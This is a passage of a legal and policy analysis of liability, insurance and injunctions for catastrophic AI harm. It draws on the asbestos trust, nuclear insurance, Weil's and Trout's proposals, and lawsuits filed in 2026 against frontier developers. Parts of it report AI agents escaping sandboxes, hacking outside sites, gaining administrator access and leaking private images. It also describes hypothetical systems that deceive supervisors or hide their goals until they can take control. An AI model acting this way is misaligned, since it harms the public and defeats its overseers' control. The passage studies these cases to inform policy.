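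It was harder to prove what the company itself knew. James Jackson, a shipyard worker, accused Johns-Manville of deliberately hiding the danger for decades, and in 1982 a jury awarded him $500,000 in punitive damages against the company, according to *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp*. An appeals court later ruled that the trial judge should not have admitted some old industry letters as evidence. But claimants could win compensation without proving a cover-up, by relying on constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known. In 1973 the same court had held several asbestos manufacturers liable because they had neither tested their products nor used scientific knowledge that had been public for more than 30 years, as ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* summarises.

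Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 and became the first company to use bankruptcy to create a fund for mass injury claims, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The fund, a trust, opened in 1988. Anyone the company's asbestos had injured, or would later injure, could claim only from the trust and could not sue the company or its insurers. The trust began paying claims in 1989, after claimants had waited about seven years.

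The plan assumed that the asbestos trust would receive 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its life and pay them in full, but more than 100,000 arrived within a year. The trust's finance chief described its history to the US Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (Lederer, 2005). In 1990 the trust cut its payments from 100% of each claim's value to 10%, and in 2001 to 5%. By September 2005 it had received 691,786 claims and paid out $3.4 billion, or about $5,200 for each claim it had resolved. A table in the records of the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013) shows the trust paying 7.5%, so a person with mesothelioma, which is nearly always fatal, received $26,250 on a claim worth $350,000. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents claimants, says the trust had paid more than $5 billion to over a million people by 2026.

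The forecasts failed even though asbestos was already a well-studied hazard. In 1983 an epidemiologist predicted about 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if many people with only slight changes on their X-rays also claimed, which is roughly what happened. Nobody has comparable data on harm from AI, so a fund that relied on a forecast of claims could easily underestimate them too.

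Asbestos victims had the advantage that their illnesses appeared gradually, while the company went on making other products that could help fund their compensation. The trust received up to 80% of the company's shares and a fifth of its future profits, according to a court history that Syfert reproduces. An AI catastrophe could happen within days and make the developer's shares worthless. If the developer survived, a trust that owned it would depend on its profits, so the victims would have a financial interest in further scaling.

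### Weil's proposal for near misses

A company that could never pay for a catastrophe can usually pay for a smaller accident. Gabriel Weil proposes that when such an accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk as well as the harm the accident caused.

The main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system's goals plainly differ from its operators', and a more patient system might have hidden that difference until it could do much more damage. If using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. Weil would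 divide that amount among the patients, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for a claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × CP/CT × EP/EA

- N is the expected harm that would be too large for anyone to pay for, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
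- CP is the claimant's own loss.
- CT is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected.
- EP measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury would also halve the risk, EP is 1.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

Suppose a developer releases a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The model also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that costs a hospital $10 million, and this is the only kind of accident for which the developer could be made to pay. If the accident happens, the hospital is awarded $10 billion, or 1,000 times its loss. Because the developer has a 10% chance of paying this, it expects to pay $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

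Weil uses CT inconsistently. In the formula it is expected harm, but later in the same post it is the harm the system has actually done. On that second reading, CT is $10 million and the award is only $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk. The drug trial example has the same problem, since its $2 billion award doesn't account for the chance that no patient would ever be hurt. The expected-harm definition does what Weil wants.

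That version also deals with a developer that prevents small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, as long as the developer can pay the award. Suppose it makes the hospital accident ten times rarer. CT falls to $100,000 and the award rises to $100 billion, so the expected payment is still $1 billion. But a developer worth $50 billion could pay only half of that award, so its expected payment would fall to $500 million even though the catastrophe is just as likely. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that companies might suppress small accidents in this way, and relies on the two E terms to discourage it. Those terms would reduce the award for accidents that have little to do with the catastrophic risk, but they would not help when the award is more than the company can pay.

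If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, human extinction would mean a loss of $80 quadrillion for the eight billion people killed. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $80 billion, which is more than most developers could pay.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes claimants could rarely prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could relax that rule, but the US Constitution's guarantee of due process would still limit how large the awards can be.

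The leading case is *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer refused to settle claims against a driver, Curtis Campbell, and exposed him to a judgment far above his coverage. Utah's courts awarded the Campbells $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, explaining that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Utah's court then reduced it to about $9 million. At that ratio, the hospital's $10 million loss would support about $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of what Weil's formula requires.

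The Court has upheld larger multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it allowed $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, a multiple of 526, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. This is the most helpful precedent for Weil because the Court considered harm that did not happen. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm had to be to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of the $10 billion in the example reflects risk to parties other than the hospital.

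Part of the problem is that Weil's award is called punitive, although its purpose is to make a developer pay for a risk whether or not the developer deserves punishment. A legislature could do this more safely by making the developer pay a charge to the state. That would also avoid giving a patient who lost $100,000 a further $20 million for a danger that everyone else faced too.

### Estimating the odds

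A jury applying the formula needs a value for N, and its estimate of a small probability can greatly change the award. If the chance of catastrophe in the hospital case is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the award falls from $10 billion to $100 million. In another paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout predicts that such awards would vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards.

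Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, even if nobody states it. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can often act on a rough judgement. It can require a secure sandbox whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million, whereas the size of a damages award depends on which figure is right.

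Weil suggests estimating N from tests of the model. Testers would list the ways it might cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely it is to be capable of each and how likely it is to act that way if it can. Current tests are not yet good enough for this. Anthropic has said its own tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Developers would also have a new reason not to make these estimates, since any they wrote down could be used to set the award against them.

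The proposal works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. In the hospital example there are 1,000 accidents for every catastrophe, so each award has to cover a thousandth of the $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If there were only ten accidents, each award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil says that if small accidents turn out to be rare, regulators may need to license models before release, as they do with medicines, as a backstop.

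Warnings seem fairly common for agents that escape from tests. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and the July attack did real damage but was not a disaster. There might be no such warning before a model helps someone design a new pathogen, or before a system takes control after behaving well until it was able to do so. The second possibility worries Weil most.

### Insurance on the nuclear model

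In the 1950s, American electricity companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has renewed several times, most recently in 2024.

Each US nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, the insurance and contributions would provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. After a major accident, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. All claims go to the operator's insurance, even if a supplier was at fault.

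Europe's Paris Convention has a similar structure, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

The American scheme is popular with people who write about AI, but no disaster has properly tested it. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million, and reactor owners have never had to contribute to the shared layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion. Japanese law did not limit the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay and the government had to rescue it.

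### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophe. Only the developer would be liable. Its liability would be strict but capped, and it would have to buy insurance.

Compulsory insurance would turn a remote and uncertain loss into a yearly expense. This would help because the companies that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, and insurers would not rely on a founder's view of the risk when setting premiums. Insurers could also inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules, since a disaster would cost them money. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body once helped to remove a power company's chief executive by telling the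 board and the regulator about warnings he had ignored.

Weil objects that a limit on liability leaves the public to bear the largest risks, which matter most. This may be tolerable in nuclear power, because regulators know what makes a plant safe and can require it. No equivalent rules exist for AI systems more capable than today's. Trout answers that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay, as Fukushima showed, so a higher limit backed by insurance would be an improvement.

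Which of them is right depends on the company. Trout suggests that a liability limit much above $200 billion would probably reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. If the developer were a start-up worth $10 billion, a $200 billion limit with compulsory insurance would provide far more money for victims. The same limit would benefit Google, whose parent company is worth trillions, because a court could take more without it.

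The money would also be hard to find. If insurers can offer one company only about $20 billion, someone else would have to provide the other $180 billion. Nuclear operators share such costs across more than 90 reactors, but five leading AI developers splitting the $180 billion would owe $36 billion each. They might owe it just as investors were abandoning the whole industry, since their models have similar designs and may share faults. The insurance contract would also have to define an AI incident, which is harder than defining a release of radiation. If a person uses advice from three companies' models to attack a power grid, it is unclear which company's insurer should pay.

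Trout's later article is more cautious and recommends compulsory cover only for catastrophes, provided by a specialised insurer that the largest developers would ideally own together. Under this proposal, a developer could not insure itself through a company it owns alone, because such an insurer would have little reason to be strict.

For risks too large for any insurer to cover, Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort. A developer would pay a fee before each large training run, based on how likely the run was to cause a disaster. The early nuclear scheme also charged for government cover, but it multiplied a plant's power output by a fixed rate, so operators did not lower their fee by being safer. To set the fee for AI developers, Trout would survey experts every year and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts would earn more for answers that were more common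 than the group had predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the most profitable strategy. The developers' fees would help to pay for safety research.

A payment method can give experts a reason to report what they believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. Trout also admits that the method needs more testing. Still, unlike Weil's proposal, a fee does not depend on a small accident happening and is not subject to the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

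The table compares the proposals for the model in the hospital example, which creates about $1 billion of expected harm. It assumes the developer is worth $50 billion and would lose everything in a catastrophe without insurance.

| Rule | Main payment | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $10 million after the small accident, or all it owns after a catastrophe | $6 million |
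| Weil's formula | $10 billion after the small accident | About $1 billion |
| Weil's formula, limited to nine times the loss | $90 million after the small accident | $15 million |
| Compulsory insurance up to $200 billion | A premium equal to the expected payout | $21 million |
| Trout's fee, set at the expected catastrophic harm | $1 billion before training | About $1 billion |

Insurance helps victims much more than it deters developers when the possible harm is this large. Only Trout's fee and the full version of Weil's formula make the developer bear nearly the whole risk, and both require an estimate that nobody can yet make with confidence.

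### Payment for risk without harm

Most people a developer endangers will never be hurt. In the example, if only Americans are at risk, the expected harm of $1 billion comes to about $3 each, which is too little for anyone to sue over. A lawsuit on everyone's behalf would also face the Supreme Court's holding in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people generally cannot claim damages in federal court for a risk that never led to harm.

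Asbestos cases show why courts are reluctant to compensate people for a risk alone. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway worker had breathed asbestos dust for years but was not ill, and the Supreme Court refused to let him claim for his fear of cancer. Quimbee's *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* describes a plaintiff who did not have cancer either when he sued, but who already had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and evidence that cancer was likely. In 1986 a federal appeals court accepted that he could claim for the probable cancer too. An existing injury helps a court separate serious risks from slight ones.

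Paying people only because they were exposed can also leave less for those who become ill. By 2002, a growing share of the claims on the Johns-Manville trust came from people without cancer, many of whom had no symptoms. Weinstein and Lifland approved new rules that made some of those claims harder to make and raised the standard value of a mesothelioma claim from $200,000 to $350,000. An AI compensation fund that paid everyone who had been at risk could run out of money in the same way.

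The case is stronger for compensating people who spend money because of a risk. Some American states let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of regular medical checks. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and a hospital that received such a notice would have to search its systems even if the agents had taken nothing. The cost of that search would be easy to measure and would result entirely from the developer's conduct. Negligence law may not cover it because the loss is purely financial, so a legislature would probably have to create a right to recover it.

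The public as a whole is the sensible claimant for the remaining risk. A government can collect a fee or penalty without dividing it into millions of $3 payments, and can spend the money on reducing the danger.

### Bills that would limit liability

Some bills would instead limit developers' liability. Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from civil liability for the largest harms, according to PPC Land. These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, or someone's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

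OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it. An Anthropic official told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

There are serious reasons to offer developers some protection from liability. They cannot supervise everything that millions of people do with a general-purpose model, and a single verdict after a disaster could bankrupt even a careful company. The promise of protection can also persuade companies to accept oversight that a legislature is unwilling to impose. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private system of oversight. The protection would cover only tort claims for harm from users' misuse, and companies would remain liable under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. A milder version would let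 victims sue but presume that a participating developer had behaved reasonably unless the victims proved otherwise.

The nuclear industry got a limit on its liability, but in exchange it had to guarantee victims about $16 billion without proof of fault. SB 3444 requires much less of AI developers in return for limiting theirs. Publishing reports is cheap, and California already requires it of the same companies. A developer that published a poor safety plan and then carelessly caused a disaster would owe the victims nothing unless it had been reckless. The bill could also make a larger disaster cheaper for the developer than a smaller one. A developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could have to pay all of it, but at $1.1 billion it could owe nothing.

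In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats began preparing bills on AI companies' liability and independent testing of advanced systems (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). They take control in January, but President Trump could veto anything they pass.

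## Asking courts to stop development

Courts usually let a risky business carry on and make it pay for any harm it causes. That works badly when the harm could exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay, so some claimants want judges to intervene before any harm occurs. Between September and November 2026, Florida, a group of four nonprofits and California each asked a state court for an injunction against one or more frontier developers. No judge is known to have ruled on any of the three requests.

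### What a claimant must show

To get a court order stopping development, a claimant needs a legal right that the defendant is violating or is about to violate. The company's plans must amount to a recognised wrong, such as negligence, deception or nuisance, and fear of them is not enough. The claimant must also show that an injury is likely and irreparable, meaning that money paid afterwards could not put it right. The order has to be clear enough for the defendant to obey and the judge to supervise, because a defendant who breaks it is in contempt of court and can face fines or jail.

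A judge can issue an injunction after a trial, or a temporary one before it. Before a trial, the judge has to predict who will win and weigh the harm that waiting would do to each side and to the public. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. It held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, and it gave great weight to the Navy's need for realistic training. An AI developer could make a similar argument about competition with China.

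Judges call the injunction an extraordinary remedy, even in cases about new technology. In a Vermont court case, a man sought an emergency order against software updates that he said would destroy four autonomous AI presences. The judge cited the state's usual rule that a claimant's right to an injunction must be clear.

California makes it easier for governments to get injunctions. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that delay would hurt the public more than an injunction would hurt the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

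Private claimants get no such presumption. To get an injunction before trial, they normally have to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's sales are about $137 million a day, so the security for a freeze lasting several months could be far more than any nonprofit could afford. An injunction after trial requires no security, but it might come years later.

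Courts sometimes stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. In the late 1970s, SCA Services was burying toxic chemicals at Wilsonville, Illinois, partly above an abandoned coal mine. The state's environmental agency had issued permits, but villagers feared that the ground would sink and release the chemicals. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the court required too high a probability of harm. In his view, the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a claimant should have to prove. People who want to stop AI development need something like Ryan's rule, but his opinion does not bind any court.

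### Public nuisance and *People v. ConAgra*

All three claimants rely at least partly on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. In California, the interference must be substantial and affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court can order abatement, which means the defendant must remove the nuisance or pay for its removal.

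The state's leading modern case concerns lead paint. Lead damages children's brains, and toddlers swallow it in dust and flakes from old walls. The federal government banned lead paint in homes in 1978, but millions of older homes still contained it. Santa Clara County sued several manufacturers in 2000, and nine other California cities and counties later joined the case. They argued that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier while knowing it could poison children. A Sherwin-Williams staff magazine had called white lead a "deadly cumulative poison" in 1904.

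After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and the food company ConAgra, which had inherited a paint maker's liabilities, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing lead paint hazards. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld their liability but limited it to homes built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that they had promoted lead paint for indoor use after that. The trial court then reduced the fund to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

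The companies were liable because they had promoted a use of the paint that they knew was dangerous. Making and selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, would not have been enough. The fund was for removing paint, not for compensating children the paint had already poisoned, and the companies would have got back anything left after four years.

Several other states' courts have refused to extend public nuisance law this far. In 2008 Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a verdict against lead paint makers because they no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly for the same reason.

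A frontier developer would find it hard to use that defence for harm during training, because it is running the computers at the time. The promotion requirement could be a bigger problem for California. Advertisements helped put lead paint on bedroom walls, whereas a misleading statement about a sandbox does not help an agent escape from it. California can answer that the requirement makes sense for a product in other people's homes, but not when a company's own activity creates the danger.

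In the lead paint case, the companies settled nineteen years after the county sued, and more than half a century after the promotion they were liable for. A court dealing with AI would have to act much sooner for an injunction to be useful.

### Florida's request for outside oversight

Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 is mainly about ChatGPT. It has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks damages, OpenAI's gains from the alleged wrongdoing, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the state had cited a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September the federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026,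 *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). This latest reported ruling did not address whether Florida's claims are sound.

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also restrict the collection of children's data, misleading claims about safety, and features that make the chatbot seem human or prolong conversations. Uthmeier wants the order to bind Sam Altman as well, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

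The state's evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also includes a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated by then were not known to have caused real-world harm. The number of incidents suggests that agents often misbehave in small ways, but it is weaker evidence that irreparable injury is likely before trial.

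Florida's lawyers called the request unusual because the defendants had publicly endorsed it. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, referring to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This overstates what OpenAI had asked for, because Altman had agreed that the industry should pace its development, not that a court should restrain one company while its rivals continued. OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". It also pointed out that it had paused training its most capable models until it added safeguards, but it resumed that training at the start of October. The motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

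Florida's claims concern a product that OpenAI offers to people in Florida, but the best evidence for restricting development concerns unreleased agents that attacked organisations elsewhere. A judge could keep minors off ChatGPT without restricting development. To win limits on development too, Florida has to show that OpenAI's training endangers people in Florida. This is plausible, since an agent with internet access can reach a hospital in Miami as easily as a company in New York, but a lawsuit about a chatbot is poorly suited to proving it.

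### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders they want. The first would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable one on the day of the complaint. The second would stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

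The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that break other laws. They call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- making AI systems that improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most mental work) or superintelligence;
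- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Existing law clearly forbids some hacking, though it may require intent. No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits argue that building it is a public nuisance.

The nonprofits cite several incidents in addition to the executives' warnings. Platkin LLP alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained access to an Australian health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. According to the news reports it cites, the first two incidents involved OpenAI's agents and the last two involved Anthropic's. The nonprofits need evidence against each defendant, and a statement by Mark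 Zuckerberg that AI raises safety concerns does not show that Meta's agents have attacked anyone.

Since 2004, private parties suing under the Unfair Competition Law have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

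California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, and the court held that this time could count as a loss if the staff had not done the work for the lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of getting into court. They may find it harder to link their spending to each company. If a group moved staff from children's online safety to AI risk because of what OpenAI's agents did in July, Google might not have caused it any loss.

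Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no judge had ruled.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did. It brought claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and it seeks abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. As a government claimant, it does not have to show that it lost money.

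The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections when it trained and tested models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it worked under strict control and constant oversight. The state also says the company broke its internal policies, and that a swarm of its agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves from the company's experiments. If the state can prove that OpenAI knowingly made false assurances, its case will be closer to the lead paint case than if it can prove only carelessness.

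The state accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies develop it safely, and it does not object to strong models as such. Its complaints are about containment, monitoring and candour, so an order to improve those would fit its case much better than an order to stop training.

OpenAI has conceded that the agents were running with reduced safeguards, but not that it broke the law. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so no formal answer was due by early December. OpenAI's best defence against an injunction may be the repairs it has made. Injunctions are meant to prevent future harm, so California's courts generally do not issue them against conduct that is unlikely to recur. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline and can stop them much faster than before. The state can reply that OpenAI had also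 tightened its safeguards in August, a month before another agent reached the internet. It can also argue that the danger remains as long as OpenAI is free to drop its precautions. The repairs would not protect OpenAI from penalties for what it did in July.

### Whether a judge can write the order

A court order freezing capability would be hard to define. Suppose a company trains a model that is better at mathematics than its predecessor, equally good at programming and worse at hacking. The two sides could argue for months about whether it is "more capable". An existing model can also do much more with better tools or more time to reason, so a company might break the order without training anything.

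The freeze would also set a different limit for each company, so a rival could not legally catch up with the leader even by building a safer model. It would do little about the danger from existing models, including those that attacked Hugging Face.

An order for safeguards can be much more precise. A judge could forbid OpenAI to train agents on any computer with a route to the internet, and require an outside tester to try to break out of the sandbox before each large run. An inspector could check both. Since OpenAI already trains its frontier models offline, the first requirement would change little in practice, but it would make dropping that precaution contempt of court. Florida's request for "independent guardrails" is less precise because it doesn't specify who would set them or how strict they must be.

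Judges have supervised technical matters before, with expert help. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what the buildings were designed to hold, because overcrowding was causing deadly failures in medical care. The lower court had chosen the number after hearing experts. But Congress had authorised limits of this kind, and counting prisoners is far easier than measuring the capability of an AI system.

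A court has also stopped research until someone assessed its risks. In 1984 a federal judge blocked University of California scientists from spraying crops with bacteria genetically altered to prevent frost damage. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court upheld the order because the federal agency that approved the experiment had not properly considered the environmental risks, but it lifted a wider ban on approving similar experiments. The trials took place in 1987. The judges had to decide only whether the agency had done the assessment that the law required, not how dangerous the bacteria were. No comparable federal law requires an assessment before an AI training run, so a court would have to find that duty in negligence or nuisance law.

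### Whether the danger is too speculative

Lawyers are sceptical that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* In the nearest precedent, two men asked a federal court in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled against them in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them the right to sue.

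AI claimants have a better case than those who sued over the collider. Physicists had reviewed the collider's safety and found no danger, whereas several heads of AI companies say their technology could be catastrophic. AI agents have also already escaped and attacked outsiders. The federal limits on who may sue do not bind state courts, where all three claimants have filed. However, chief executives' predictions of human extinction are still only forecasts.

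The harder problem is that claimants cannot prove the injury too large for anyone to pay for, and a developer can pay for most of the injuries they can prove. Suppose a judge expects 40 more escapes before trial, each costing a victim $500,000, for a total of $20 million that OpenAI could easily pay. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance that an escape will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss from that danger is $100 million, five times as much, and OpenAI could never pay $1 trillion if the harm occurred. A judge who follows *Winter* would set the second danger aside because it is unlikely. A judge who follows Justice Ryan would count it, and might well order a precaution that cost $50 million.

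Ryan's approach makes sense for catastrophic risks, but it needs a limit. If severe enough harm made up for any lack of evidence, someone could stop almost any research by imagining a way it could end the world. A sensible limit would be to require evidence that the first steps towards the disaster have already happened or are likely. Repeated escapes would meet this requirement for a large cyberattack, but they would do less to support a claim that AI will exterminate humanity.

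Some smaller injuries are irreparable too. OpenAI's agents have leaked ChatGPT users' private images, and payment cannot make them private again. Claimants can therefore ask for better containment because of harm that has already occurred, without persuading a judge that civilisation is at risk. The same containment would give some protection against that larger danger. This reasoning does not support a freeze, which is hard to justify except by the larger danger.

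### Whether legislatures should decide

A lawsuit is a clumsy way to make policy for an industry. The judge hears only from the parties and the experts they choose, and can bind only the defendants. An order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic and Google free to continue, and even the nonprofits' suit would not cover Chinese developers. A legislature can hear from everyone affected, write rules for all companies and create an agency to update the rules.

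Courts have sometimes declined to stop or limit industrial pollution. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant wanted a court to stop its dust and vibration. New York's highest court thought controlling air pollution was a job for government, not for a private lawsuit. The plant had cost $45 million and the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000, so the court let the plant keep running if it paid the neighbours. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states wanted a federal court to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The US Supreme Court refused because Congress had already given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency.

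Neither decision fits AI very well. The remedy in *Boomer* depends on the defendant being able to pay, which is in doubt for a catastrophe. The power companies won because a statute had put an agency in charge, and no federal agency has similar authority over AI training. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but it has no compulsory timetable and no penalties, as EconoTimes notes. Legislatures have also already passed laws that apply generally. California's legislature gave the state's attorney general power to sue over public nuisances and made no exception for new technology.

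This answers the objection to an order that makes a company fix a specific danger, but it is much less convincing as a defense of a freeze. Whether society should give up the benefits of more capable AI for years, and risk falling behind other countries, is a political choice of the kind Congress is now considering. A court that made that choice could not easily adjust the terms as the technology changed.

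A negotiated freeze could also face an antitrust challenge. The subscribers in the suit ABC News reported already accuse several of the same companies of agreeing to slow down. If all five companies settled with the nonprofits by accepting the same limit on their products, the subscribers could argue that the settlement was an agreement between competitors. An order that a judge imposes after a trial is not such an agreement.

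### Code, research and free speech

The First Amendment stops American courts from restricting speech except in narrow circumstances, and programmers have persuaded several courts that computer code can be speech. OpenAI already relies on free speech in a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow has argued in reply that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That dispute is about a chatbot's replies to a user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

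Training a model is less like speech than a chatbot's replies are. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Under the court's test, such an order must serve a substantial public interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule requiring agents to train offline would easily pass this test, but a complete freeze would be more likely to fail because it would also stop a lot of harmless research.

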